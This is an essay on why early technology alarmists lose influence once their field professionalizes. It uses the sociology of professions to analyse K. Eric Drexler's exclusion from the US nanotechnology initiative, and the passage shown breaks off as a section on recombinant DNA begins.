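# Why early technology alarmists get sidelined once their field professionalizes

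## What sidelining means and how to tell it from other outcomes

Often a few people warn publicly about a technology's dangers, sometimes for years, before a government or a scientific body sets up panels, offices and research programs to deal with those dangers. The people who gave the warning do not always get a place in that work, which is puzzling, because noticing a danger first looks like a qualification for working on it. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized nanotechnology in the 1980s, also warned of its dangers. In February 2005 he presented his ideas to a National Research Council committee that was studying the US nanotechnology program. *Molecules, machines and miracles* (Keiper, 2005) reports that he looked on as IBM's Don Eigler called those ideas "speculation," "supposition" and "fantasy." About five years later Keiper wrote in the Wall Street Journal that none of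 the program's research money had gone to the kind of nanotechnology Drexler proposed (passage reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Recent commentary*).

An early alarmist is someone who publicly warns about a risk from a technology before any institution is responsible for that risk. An inspector who reports a fault to an agency that already handles such faults is not an early alarmist. The word "alarmist" usually implies exaggeration, but here it is neutral and includes people whether they turned out to be right or wrong.

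A concern professionalizes as it gains paid posts, funders, accepted methods, credentials and official bodies. These rarely arrive together. A concern may have a funder for ten years before it has a credential, so there is seldom a single date when the amateurs became outsiders.

A person is sidelined when they lose influence over the institutions their own warning helped create. Sidelining is narrower than obscurity, since a sidelined person can still sell books and appear on television. The term also doesn't imply injustice, because a committee may have good reasons for keeping someone out.

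### Five outcomes that are easy to confuse

Suppose a metallurgist called Ruiz warns in the newspapers that a new type of bridge cable can snap without visible wear. No agency inspects cables at the time. Ten years later a bridge collapses, and parliament creates a Cable Safety Board. At least five things can then happen to Ruiz.

A metallurgist who raised an early alarm is sidelined in the plain sense if she asks for a seat and cannot get one. The minister may strike her name from the list, or the statute may reserve the seats for licensed structural engineers, and she cannot become one without starting over.

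Ruiz may turn down a seat that the minister offers her, because board members may not talk to journalists and she thinks journalists got the board created. She then has as little influence as if the minister had blocked her, but the choice was hers. Some cases fall between being blocked and declining, because the offer carries terms that someone with the person's known views could hardly accept. Whether such an offer amounts to sidelining depends partly on whether the other members had to accept the same terms.

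Ruiz may join the board and lose the argument. She proposes replacing every cable within two years, and the board votes eleven to one for an inspection every five years instead. Its report reads much as it would have without her. The board has rejected her claim, but it heard the claim from a voting member.

Her organization may lose its place. For ten years Ruiz has run Cable Watch, a volunteer group that keeps the country's only register of cable failures. The board starts its own register, donors conclude that Cable Watch is no longer needed, and it closes. Ruiz may lose her own place in the field, or she may start work at the board a month later, so the closure alone does not show whether she was sidelined.

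The board may instead make her its first chief inspector. This is absorption, the opposite of sidelining, in which the early alarmist takes a post or a leading role in the new institution. But a chief inspector has to defend the board's compromises in public, and old allies may complain that she has gone quiet.

One outcome can also lead to another, as when a founder serves a term and then fails to win reappointment. A field can even exclude an advocate and still adopt some of the ideas that person promoted. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, gives the example of phrenology, the doctrine that the bumps on a skull reveal mental faculties. Anatomists in early 19th-century Edinburgh kept the phrenologist George Combe out of the scientific community, while physiological psychology adopted selected ideas from phrenology's founder, Franz Joseph Gall.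 Whether an idea survived is therefore poor evidence of whether its advocate had a say or was shut out.

### A three-part test

Showing that an early alarmist was sidelined requires evidence that an institution grew partly out of their warning, that they could have expected a role in it, and that someone's decision or a rule kept them out.

The early alarmist's warning must have helped bring about the institution, because otherwise the alarmist was merely someone worried about the same thing. The warning need not be the only cause, since accidents and elections usually play a part too. The best evidence of the link comes from the people who voted for the funding or drafted the law. In Drexler's case, the magazine The New Atlantis (2004) reported that lawmakers who discussed nanotechnology's industrial potential had in mind molecular manufacturing, his proposal to build products atom by atom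 with programmable molecular machines.

Whether someone could have expected a role is harder to judge. Ruiz, a working metallurgist, could have expected one, but a novelist who had written a thriller about a collapsing bridge could not, even if the thriller did more than Ruiz to move parliament. The judgment is hard because a new institution partly decides what counts as a qualification. If the Cable Safety Board defines the relevant expertise as structural engineering, Ruiz is unqualified by the board's own definition, and an observer who adopts that definition has let the board decide the case in its own favor. It is safer to check whether, before the board existed, ministries asked for her advice, journals published her, and comparable boards elsewhere included metallurgists.

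Evidence of a decision or a rule should come with a name and a date, or with a text. Combe's case is a good model. As Gieryn recounts, Combe failed to get the chair of Logic at Edinburgh University, the Edinburgh School of Arts barred phrenologists from its lecture halls, the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely admitted phrenological topics, and Combe could not form a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Where nothing of this kind turns up, the person may have been too old or too ill to serve, or may simply have moved on to other work. (Combe still fails the test as a whole, because nobody built an institution in response to a warning of his.)

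A person can pass all three parts of the test and still have been wrong about the technology. People who feel shut out also tend to write about what happened to them more than people who got the job do, so a collection of famous stories will probably make sidelining look more common than it was.

### Boundary work

Sociologists have studied the growth of professions for a long time, and three of their accounts bear on early alarmists.

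Philosophers have looked for a property that all science has and nothing else does. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, the possibility that observed facts could refute a theory. Gieryn, a sociologist at Indiana University, instead asked how scientists draw the line in practice, when jobs and money depend on it. He says scientists do "boundary work" when they attribute selected characteristics to science, such as its methods or values, to mark some other activity as non-science. They select different characteristics for different opponents. John Tyndall, who gave public lectures at London's Royal Institution in Victorian times, described science as empirical and practically useful when his rival was the Church, but as theoretical and a form of high culture when his rivals were engineers and craftsmen. Gieryn does not accuse Tyndall of bad faith, since science is all of these things. In a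 later book, *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn examined further disputes, including those over cold fusion and organic farming, and found no stable criteria that separate science from other activities.

Gieryn names three goals that prompt boundary work. A profession may want to expand into territory that others claim. It may want a monopoly of authority and resources, and so brand its rivals "pseudo" or "amateur." Or it may want to protect its autonomy by blaming outsiders for bad consequences. His example of the third goal is a 1982 report by a National Academy of Sciences panel on how American technology was reaching the Soviet military. The panel separated basic university research from its applications, traced the leaks mostly to equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade, and recommended that university research stay free of restrictions.

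An early alarmist can threaten both a profession's monopoly and its autonomy. Someone who claims to speak for the same science, and whose success might redirect the same grants, is a rival, and on Gieryn's account we would expect established scientists to respond with labels as well as arguments. Someone who says that the research itself is dangerous invites outside control, and we would expect scientists to answer that the danger lies with whoever misuses the results. Appealing directly to the public is likely to make matters worse. Combe told his audiences to test phrenology by their own observations, and the philosopher William Hamilton replied that an ignorant public could not follow the finer points. But a profession that wants to expand has reason to welcome a warning that enlarges its territory. *Bounding an emerging technology* (Kaplan and Radin, 2011) applies this kind of analysis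 to Drexler's dispute with the chemist Richard Smalley, and treats who may speak for nanotechnology as a political question.

If insiders called someone a crank, there was a contest over authority, but the insult doesn't show who was right. The anatomists, for example, did boundary work against phrenology, which was false.

### Jurisdiction

Andrew Abbott, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, starts from work rather than rhetoric. In *The System of Professions* (1988), he argues that professions compete for jurisdiction, the recognized right to decide a kind of question, and that abstract knowledge gives a group its edge. Daniel Little's *The professions as an object of study* (2008) quotes the central passage, in which Abbott argues that any occupation can obtain a license, as beauticians do, or write an ethics code, as real estate agents do, but only a group with an abstract system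 of knowledge can redefine a new problem as its own, as medicine did with alcoholism, obesity and hyperactivity in children.

Competition starts when social or technical change weakens a profession's hold on its work or opens a new niche, as computers did. It can end with one profession taking over another's work, or with some form of sharing, as between lawyers and accountants. A 2019 review of Abbott's book, also titled *The system of professions*, gives psychotherapists taking over work from clergy as an example of the first outcome. But in *Religion, Psychiatry, and Problems of Everyday Life* (1980), Abbott had questioned the common view that psychiatrists inherited the job of dealing with people's everyday troubles from the clergy.

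A public warning creates a problem that no profession yet handles. On Abbott's account, neighboring professions then take it up with the methods they already have, so toxicologists measure doses and economists estimate the cost of the damage. This can sideline the early alarmist even if nobody dislikes them. Because toxicologists have a method and departments full of students, while the alarmist has a message, within a few years people are asking toxicologists' questions about the technology. It follows that an alarmist who turns the warning into a method others can learn should keep more influence than one who keeps repeating it. The people who discover a danger should also keep more influence when no strong profession is equipped to handle it.

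The 2019 review argues that Abbott's theory has a great many variables and no formula for weighting them, so a reader may be able to tell where professions will fight over a jurisdiction but not which one will win.

### Personal authority and offices

Max Weber, the German sociologist who died in 1920, wrote about prophets, war leaders and churches. His work explains how founders can lose ground to their own followers, even without a rival profession. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber distinguishes three grounds on which people accept authority. Traditional authority rests on long custom. Legal authority rests on rules and belongs to an office. As Talcott Parsons explains in his introduction to the book, the holder of an office has no more authority than anyone else outside its sphere. Charismatic authority rests on trust in the exceptional qualities of one person.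 It depends on how followers regard their leader, and Weber did not mean the term as praise. He was willing to put a possible swindler in the same class as a hero.

In the pure case, the leader's staff have no salaries, ranks or fixed duties, and they live on gifts or booty. Weber thought this could not last. Followers want the group to continue, and the staff want a secure living and a normal family life, so they turn the mission into posts with regular funding. This becomes urgent when the leader dies or leaves and must be replaced. The followers may also set up training and tests for newcomers. Weber remarks that a genuine charismatic leader can oppose such tests, unlike a successor chosen by the staff.

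Weber called this process routinization and said that it usually involves conflict, because some people claim authority by personal gift and others by office. His example is the power to absolve mortal sins. At first only martyrs and ascetics with personal charisma held it, but later it belonged to the office of bishop or priest, whatever the holder's personal qualities.

This implies that an early alarmist can lose standing because the cause they founded succeeds. Once people are paid to work on it, authority comes from holding a post, and the founder's own recruits may have the strongest reason to insist on procedure. One would expect the loss to come after the money arrives and not to require a scientific dispute. A founder who takes a post keeps some authority, but only within the limits of that post.

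Weber's account best fits people who built a movement or an organization of their own. Many early alarmists have readers rather than disciples, and a panel created by statute has legal authority from its first day, so it never goes through a charismatic phase.

### The rival explanations

Boundary work, jurisdiction and routinization are general processes, and more than one can operate in the same case. Explanations of actual cases are more specific. Established scientists may protect their funding by shutting out people who seem to endanger it, as Drexler's supporters believe happened to him. Insiders may keep control by narrowing the question, as critics say happened at the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed the hazards of recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms). Some accounts of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United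 Nations body that assesses climate research, hold that governments want bodies that answer to them. Consensus procedures may also filter out alarming estimates, whoever sits on the panel. Or the alarmists may have been wrong, or lost people's trust by their own conduct. Finally, there may be no general pattern, only some memorable exclusions alongside many early alarmists who gained authority.

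## The view that established scientists protect their funding: Drexler and nanotechnology

On this view, scientists who depend on public funding push out anyone whose warnings might frighten the funders, though they may sincerely think the warnings are nonsense. Drexler's case supports the view best. A lot of funding was at stake, and his chief opponent believed that talk of danger threatened public support for the research. A lobbyist also told a columnist that his group had complained to a senator's staff about a planned study of Drexler's ideas.

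### A promoter who also gave warnings

Drexler published his first technical paper on molecular machines in 1981. His popular 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*, described "assemblers," devices that would bring reactive molecules together exactly where they should bond. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, summarizes the promises that assemblers would build anything with absolute precision and no pollution, confer something close to immortality, and let people colonize the solar system. As López (2004) retells the plan in *Bridging the Gaps*, engineers would start from biology by designing protein machines, use those to make tools from tougher materials, and then use the tools to make general-purpose assemblers that can copy themselves.

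Copying matters because a single assembler handles too little material to be useful. If each machine builds another, the population keeps doubling and eventually reaches industrial scale. The same doubling makes assemblers dangerous, because one that escaped control and fed on common materials would keep copying itself. Drexler wrote that replicating assemblers, along with thinking machines, "pose basic threats to people and to life on Earth." People came to call this runaway copying "gray goo."

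Drexler thought that someone would develop assemblers whatever anyone decided, so he wanted society to prepare rather than stop the research. In 1986 he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit in California, for that purpose. His warning was also part of his case for funding, and in 2003 he was still arguing that the potential for abuse made vigorous research by the United States and its allies imperative.

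Drexler had reasonable grounds to expect a role in a national program. He earned a doctorate in molecular nanotechnology from MIT in 1991 and turned his thesis into a technical book, *Nanosystems*, in 1992. That June he testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore. Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who later won a Nobel Prize and became Drexler's best-known critic, read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and called it "the trigger event that started my own journey in nanotechnology."

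But the hostility began before there was a national program to protect. López reports that in 1996 Gary Stix, a staff writer at Scientific American, compared Drexler's writing to the romances of Jules Verne and H. G. Wells. Drexler worked by calculation and computer modeling, while most people in the field judged work by its experiments. In *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* (2011), the physicist Richard Jones adds a social reason for distrust that doesn't depend on funding. He describes Drexler as technically trained, with impressive credentials, yet never "socialised into any of the relevant scientific communities," and closely associated with cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and transhumanism.

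### The Initiative and the alarm that followed

President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates research across federal agencies, in a speech at Caltech on January 21, 2000. Lane and Kalil, who promoted the program inside the White House, write in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2005) that Clinton's budget proposed to raise spending on nanoscale research from $270 million to $495 million in one year. Congress granted $422 million, and the Initiative was running by the fall of 2000.

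The Initiative began in 2000, though some accounts date it to 2003, when Congress passed a nanotechnology act. The act gave the existing program a basis in statute and authorized future spending. Before it passed, the administration had requested $849 million for fiscal 2004, according to the House Committee on Science's report on the House bill, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003). The date matters to the argument about funding because, when Congress took up Drexler's ideas in 2003, laboratories, agencies and companies already had a stake in how it defined the field.

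Lane and Kalil asked researchers for ambitious but plausible goals, such as storing everything in the Library of Congress in a memory the size of a sugar cube, or finding tumors too small to see. They sold the program on these goals rather than on assemblers. They also argued that the money would revive the physical sciences, which had fallen behind biomedical research in federal budgets. Their history of the idea starts with Richard Feynman's 1959 lecture "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom," in which he imagined arranging matter atom by atom, and continues with IBM's scanning tunneling microscope and the new carbon molecules, but it leaves out Drexler. Jones thinks such histories are seriously mistaken.

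In April 2000, less than three months after Clinton's speech, Wired magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that nuclear weapons take the resources of a state, but that private companies would develop genetics, nanotechnology and robotics and make them cheap and widely available. He warned that people with nanotechnology "might destroy the biosphere on which all life depends." Joy thought researchers should give up some lines of work altogether, which was the opposite of Drexler's conclusion. In November 2002, Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about swarms of predatory nanorobots, brought the same fear to a much larger audience.

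Lane and Kalil recall very little opposition to the Initiative and say that most scientists rejected Joy's specific scenarios. But anyone who ran a nanotechnology laboratory in 2002 could see that Joy, a famous software engineer, and a best-selling novelist had both used Drexler's machines to frighten people.

### The argument from funding

Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, explains his own exclusion. He says specialists first broadened the word "nanotechnology" to cover any technology with very small features, which let them use the excitement about what he calls the Feynman vision to promote work that had little to do with it. After winning funds under that name, the leaders of this coalition tried to narrow the word to exclude the Feynman vision. In his account, they misunderstood the vision's basis, distrusted its promise, and feared that public concern about its dangers would interfere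 with research funding.

The best evidence that scientists feared for their funding comes from Smalley. He had spent a decade arguing for a coordinated national program, and Baum reports that Smalley believed speculation about dangers threatened public support for the field. Drexler quotes him as saying, "We should not let this fuzzy-minded nightmare dream scare us away from nanotechnology," and adding that the Initiative should go forward. Smalley linked dismissing the danger to keeping the program funded, but this doesn't show that he dismissed the danger because of the funding. Someone who had concluded on chemical grounds that gray goo was impossible would also resent losing money over fears of it.

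Adam Keiper, in the 2004 article in The New Atlantis, adds that Drexler's vision had originally won the money. He quotes Representative Michael Burgess of Texas, who told the House in November 2003 that the country was moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication," and cites a White House web page that described manufacturing atom by atom. In Keiper's account, mainstream researchers took funds that politicians meant for something else. Regis (2004) told much the same story in *The incredible shrinking man*, a Wired profile, claiming that big science had shoved aside the godfather of nanotechnology.

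Jones doubts this hijacking story. Precision engineering, semiconductor physics, molecular electronics and colloid chemistry all existed before anyone called them nanotechnology, and they kept their own leaders and aims afterward. The British government had a nanotechnology program by 1988. Jones acknowledges that these fields had an obvious incentive to adopt the new name when large sums became available under it, but they were not drawing their funding from an idea that belonged to Drexler. Burgess's remark shows what one supporter hoped for in 2003, while Lane and Kalil's account shows that the officials who designed the American program in 1999 were pitching something else.

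Kaplan and Radin agree that deciding whose work counts as nanotechnology affects funding and legislation, but they find boundary work on both sides. They treat both Drexler and Smalley as entrepreneurs trying to steer the field, which complicates the picture of a lone outsider facing a defensive establishment. Drexler's own writing fits their account, since he regularly called his proposal "the Feynman vision." Lane and Kalil also claimed Feynman as a forerunner of their program. Jones cites historical research showing that Feynman's lecture had little immediate effect and that people attached importance to it later.

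### The hearing of April 2003

On April 9, 2003, the House science committee held a hearing, published as *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (House Committee on Science, 2003). Drexler did not testify, but Christine Peterson, cofounder of his organization, the Foresight Institute, represented his side. The other witnesses were Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes about the future of technology; Vicki Colvin, a chemist who ran a center at Rice on nanotechnology and the environment; and Langdon Winner, a political scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Kurzweil also spoke at length about self-replicating machines and praised the safety guidelines that Foresight had drafted.

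Colvin told the committee that nanorobots distracted from more real questions, such as what very small particles do inside the body. She explained her concern in her written statement, warning that the perception of danger could turn "the dream of a trillion-dollar industry into a nightmare of public backlash," even if no harm ever occurred. She asked Congress to spend five percent of the research money on societal, ethical and environmental studies.

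Peterson's only request was for a feasibility study of molecular manufacturing in which supporters and critics would each put their case to a group of unbiased physicists. She said that nobody in the technical community had done a serious one, and that neither a research program nor a useful study of the consequences could begin without it. She also complained that policymakers had so far heard only the near-term view of nanotechnology.

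The chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, said he did not share the fear of gray goo but worried that the debate itself might turn into gray goo. Another member, Nick Smith, complained in his prepared statement of "unscientific alarmist rhetoric." Even so, Peterson soon got most of what she had asked for from this committee.

### Drexler and Smalley's letters

The dispute with Smalley reached its height in the same year. In September 2001 he had published an article in Scientific American with two objections to assemblers. The "fat fingers" objection is that, to make one atom bond in the right place, a machine must also control the other atoms nearby, and there is no room for all the fingers this requires because they are made of atoms too. The "sticky fingers" objection is that an atom may bond to the finger carrying it and stay there. He wrote that placing every atom would require "magic fingers,"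 a phrase that the Foresight Nanotech Institute quotes. Also in 2001, he declared self-replicating mechanical nanobots "simply not possible in our world." *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey sympathetic to Drexler's program, objects that neither argument concerns replication and that both are arguments against mechanosynthesis, the use of mechanical positioning to guide chemical reactions.

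Drexler replied with an open letter in April 2003. Chemical & Engineering News, the American Chemical Society's news magazine, printed it on December 1 with three more letters.

In the open letter, Drexler accused Smalley of attacking a straw man, since he had never proposed fingers that grip single atoms. His assemblers would hold whole reactive molecules and bring them together, much as an enzyme or a ribosome (the part of a cell that builds proteins) does without fingers. Drexler wrote that Smalley apparently feared for research funding, and asked him to endorse an independent scientific review of molecular manufacturing.

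Smalley apologized for any offense and took it that they now agreed about fingers. He then said that larger building blocks have the same problem, since each contains several atoms that need control during the reaction. He granted that an assembler that worked like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he argued that enzymes work in water and that a machine that depends on water cannot make silicon crystals, steel, copper or most other materials of modern technology. A machine that worked without water, he said, would need a kind of chemistry that has "eluded us for centuries." He asked Drexler to say what that chemistry was.

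Drexler's second letter rejected the comparison with living things. He now described a factory with computers, conveyors and positioning devices, but no enzymes or roaming nanobots. Its machinery would carry each molecule to its place, preventing most unwanted reactions. Atoms inside a reacting molecule stay bonded to their neighbors, so nothing needs to hold them individually. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers would change the conditions or choose another target. He pointed out that chemists already make diamond, metals and semiconductors without enzymes, in some cases by deposition from vapor. He proposed that researchers start by using self-assembly to build simple machines in solution, then use the limited positional control these provided to develop more advanced ones. He again asked for an independent review.

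In his closing letter, Smalley said that pushing two molecules together produces a reaction, but usually not the one you want. To get the right one, he argued, the atoms have to follow a particular path through a space of many dimensions, and a robot arm that moves in only a few directions cannot steer them. He had seen no convincing argument that the list of reactions that would work reliably was more than "a very, very short list." He said a better tool would have to resemble an enzyme, and so would need a liquid. He also told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." Smalley had recently spoken to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston. Nearly half of the 30 best student essays he had read assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried.

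The exchange left the length of Smalley's list unsettled. Drexler cited his calculations in *Nanosystems* but no experiment in which anyone had built a part this way. Smalley gave no calculation showing that the list must be short, and he never addressed the point that chemists make diamond from vapor. He also did not respond to either request for a review. Keiper wrote that no one had sustained a scientific case against Drexler since his technical book appeared. This is weaker support for Drexler than it seems, because Jones, a critic of the theory, says that hardly anyone had examined its details.

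Kaplan and Radin argue that the magazine helped shape the dispute. They class it among "para-scientific media", publications that have close ties to scientific journals but also address other readers. In their account, such publications recruited the two men and turned many uncertainties about nanotechnology into two opposed positions. Baum does pose a yes-or-no question in his introduction, whether assemblers are "physically possible." A funder would have learned more from asking which reactions someone could try first, at what cost, and what a failure would prove. The chemists' own society published the debate and Smalley had the last word, which hardly helped Drexler.

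### How Congress changed the study

The bill that Boehlert and Mike Honda introduced on February 13, 2003, did not call for a study of molecular manufacturing. The House committee met to amend it on May 1, three weeks after Peterson's testimony. David Wu offered an amendment requiring a feasibility study, and Brad Sherman offered one requiring a safety study. In voice votes, the committee adopted both amendments but rejected a proposal from Sherman and Chris Bell to reserve five percent of the money, the share Colvin had requested, for research on societal and ethical questions. The House then passed the bill by 405 votes to 19, as AIP's *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003) reported.

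John McCain, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, reported the companion bill on September 15. The Senate passed a revised text on November 18, and the House accepted it two days later. President Bush signed it on December 3, two days after the date on the magazine issue that carried the letters. The table compares U.S. House of Representatives' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), as amended in committee, with U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), which became law.

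| | House bill, May 2003 | Act, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study, title | Molecular manufacturing | Molecular self-assembly |
| What reviewers must judge | Feasibility of manufacturing materials and devices at the molecular scale | Feasibility of molecular self-assembly for that kind of manufacturing |
| Tasks | Review the current technology, the main barriers and relevant research; seek a consensus on feasibility; if feasible, estimate a date and recommend a research agenda | None listed |
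| Deadline | Three years | First review of the program, due June 10, 2005 |
| Safety study, title | Safe nanotechnology | Responsible development of nanotechnology |
| Safety topics | Self-replicating machines and their release; distribution of molecular manufacturing development; encryption; defensive technologies; human brain extenders; artificial intelligence | Self-replicating machines and their release; encryption; defensive technologies; enhancement of human intelligence; artificial intelligence |

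In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves into a structure because of their shapes and mutual attractions, without a machine to place them. Chemists could already make structures this way in 2003. Keiper argued that the new wording had defeated the purpose of the study, because reviewers were now asked to judge whether self-assembly was possible when chemists had already done it.

The evidence about who wanted the change comes from the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group for nanotechnology companies. *Nano re-created in business's image; is this the best of all futures?*, a 2004 Semiconductor Digest column, quotes Nathan Tinker, the alliance's executive vice president. Tinker said that alliance leaders told McCain's staff in the fall of 2003 that the House version contained a troublesome section. They wanted the government to concentrate on technologies with fairly demonstrable market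 potential in the next 15 years or so. He mentioned a figure of $5 million for the feasibility study and asked, "what more would we know afterwards?"

The alliance's president, Mark Modzelewski, was blunter in comments to U.S. News, which Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* reproduces. He said reviewers might look at some aspects of molecular manufacturing, but "knowing the parties influencing the study, I doubt it." He also said the "legitimate scientific community" had no interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions." Later he ridiculed the people who blamed a "devious cabal" for the change. Tinker's account establishes that the alliance complained to McCain's staff, but it is weaker evidence that the complaint decided the outcome, because lobbyists like to take credit for what legislators do.

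Cost can't have been the main objection. The final act authorized nearly $3.7 billion over four years (Agres, *US Congress OKs nanotech bill*), more than 700 times the price Tinker mentioned.

The two texts also count against the idea that scientists protected their funding by keeping frightening ideas out of the law. Congress kept the references to self-replicating machines and their release into natural environments. U.S. News reported that a drafter had replaced "replication" with "assembly," but the House wording on feasibility never mentioned replication, and the safety study kept the term. The final wording did remove the prospect of a national body declaring molecular manufacturing feasible and recommending a research agenda for it. Such a finding would have given Drexler's supporters a claim on future budgets. The clause on the distribution of molecular manufacturing was also dropped.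 In Gieryn's terms, the change fits the defense of a monopoly over resources better than it fits protection from public alarm.

However, the documented defenders of that monopoly were businesspeople. Modzelewski invoked the scientists, and Smalley's public attacks surely made Modzelewski's argument more believable. But there is no comparable account of researchers asking the Senate for the change.

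Drexler's case is mixed by the three-part test. He could have expected a role. The decision can be traced to specific people and dates, though it removed a question from the law and did not bar him from any post. His warning is only loosely linked to the institution. His promises helped make nanotechnology famous, and the fears that Joy and Crichton spread helped produce the parts of the act about societal effects. But the Initiative existed to fund research, not to deal with the danger he had described.

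### The 2006 review and the money afterward

The National Research Council's *Statement of Task* repeated the act's instructions to study self-assembly, but the reviewers studied molecular manufacturing anyway. The same committee heard Don Eigler dismiss Drexler's ideas as fantasy. Its report, *A Matter of Size*, appeared in 2006.

Drexler thought the report was a fairly good result. In the summary that Keiper reproduced in The New Atlantis in January 2010, Drexler wrote that the committee had found the analysis of physical principles to be based on accepted scientific knowledge. He wrote that the committee nevertheless considered theoretical calculations insufficient, thought only experiments could answer the critical questions, and believed such research deserved support. Keiper called the summary fair, although it puts the more favorable findings first. The committee also concluded that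 nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions such systems would achieve, or their error rates, speed and efficiency. It favored funding investigators who could produce experimental demonstrations connected to the theory.

The change of wording in 2003 did less harm than Keiper had feared. The council considered Drexler's ideas, judged them "unproven," and made a recommendation that allowed for further work by him, or at least by experimenters who shared his goal. But Keiper complained that by 2010 the Initiative had not funded even "the basic exploratory experiments" that the council had called for.

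How true this is depends on what one counts. In a comment under Keiper's post, Jones said there had been a lot of work on chemical reactions with scanning tunneling microscopes, which use a fine tip to move individual atoms, and that the Initiative had no doubt paid for some of it. He also mentioned machines built from DNA, which Drexler by then regarded as the way forward. Keiper was right if only a coordinated program aimed at molecular manufacturing counts, but if the work Jones described counts too, money was reaching the early stages of the path Drexler had sketched in his second letter to Smalley.

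Congress has continued to fund the Initiative year by year. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* explains that the 2003 act authorized specific sums only through fiscal 2008, though many of its other provisions have no end date. By the early 2020s the agencies were spending about $2 billion a year. A little money has gone to work closer to Drexler's proposal. The Department of Energy held a workshop on "atomically precise manufacturing" in 2015 and then funded a few projects under that name, some of which use microscope tips to position atoms. No government has paid for the large engineering program that Drexler wanted.

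### Was money the obstacle, or the lack of an experiment?

IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology?* answers Keiper directly. The article accepts that there may have been backroom politics but doubts that politics explains the lack of results. Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, two of Drexler's leading allies, continued to publish long theoretical works after 2006, although the council had just said theory was not enough. Meanwhile, Philip Moriarty, a physicist in Britain, obtained funding for experiments. The article suggests that advocates should follow his example and win over funders with results.

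The article also asks why nobody could find money for the experiments if Google and NASA could support Singularity University, a new school for teaching about such futures. That argument is poor, since schools and laboratories appeal to different donors. Moriarty's example is harder to dismiss because it shows that a public funder would pay for experiments on mechanosynthesis when the applicant had a working laboratory and a specific proposal. But the example comes from Britain, where the American lobby had no say.

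Jones offers a scientific reason for the shortage of experiments. *Engines of Creation* took the machinery of living cells as proof that molecular machines can work. But physics in water at that scale differs greatly from physics in a factory, so biological machines work on different principles from gears and conveyors, and Jones thinks Drexler drew the wrong lessons from them. He also notes that chemistry done with a microscope tip had proved harder and less useful than people expected. In his view, Drexler's book gave few details on which to base a laboratory program. If he is right, a fair-minded grant reviewer would have rejected most proposals for molecular manufacturing without considering gray goo.

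Drexler's supporters can answer that the reasoning is circular. Experiments with single atoms need costly equipment and years of salaries. If agencies fund only work that already has experimental results, an unfunded idea never gets the results it needs to qualify. A field can also seem to have no experimental route because nobody has been paid to look for one. The House bill would have required the reviewers to look for one by identifying barriers and drawing up a research agenda.

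Not everyone was shut out, however. By the beginning of 2004 Merkle was working with a government-funded nanotechnology center at Georgia Tech, so being known as a Foresight leader did not always exclude someone. Colvin's career is stronger evidence. She warned Congress about harm from nanotechnology and asked for a share of the budget to study it, when the National Science Foundation was already supporting her center. She was warning about particles that chemists could make, measure and test on cells, whereas Drexler was warning about machines that nobody could build. A theory that scientists shut out anyone who raises a danger cannot explain Colvin's career, but Abbott's account of jurisdiction can, because the danger she raised fell within the field of people who had a method for studying it.

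Insiders may have welcomed Colvin because they expected her research to reassure the public, in which case funding would explain both her acceptance and Drexler's exclusion. The effect of money is also hard to isolate because Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, later put part of the blame on the advocates' own conduct, and because Drexler retreated from his position on self-replicating machines.

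After 2006, the agencies could have offered a small sum, say $5 million, for attempts at mechanosynthesis, which would have tested the explanations better than any amount of testimony. A lack of credible applicants would have supported Jones, but if the agencies had received many good proposals and refused to fund them, that would have supported Drexler.

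## The view that insiders keep control by narrowing the question: recombinant DNA

The people who raised the public alarm about recombinant DNA ran the laboratories doing the work, unlike Drexler, who never ran one of the laboratories that got the nanotechnology money. They went on to draft the first safety rules, and critics think this is how they kept control. The molecular biologists described the danger as microbes escaping from a laboratory, which made it a question for molecular biologists and excluded concerns about weapons, eugenics or profits.

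Three scholars have done much to develop this argument. According to Fredrickson's summary in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Sheldon Krimsky's 1982 book *Genetic Alchemy* criticized how the organizers of the 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, picked participants, reached decisions, limited the discussion, left out the public and handled dissent. Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, argues that governments, companies, scientists and parts of the public settled the issues by pressing their interests, not by solving the technical problems. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually bred distrust.

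Several people who wrote this history also took part in it. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) reports that Susan Wright raised the issue as a faculty member at the University of Michigan, and Krimsky sat on a citizens' board that reviewed the research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* (Leber, 2025) argues that both helped turn the Cambridge dispute into a myth by making it look more revolutionary than it was. On the other side, Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which issued the rules, from 1975 to 1981. The conference tapes and letters from the time are better evidence than any of these writers' judgments.

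### From a phone call to a moratorium

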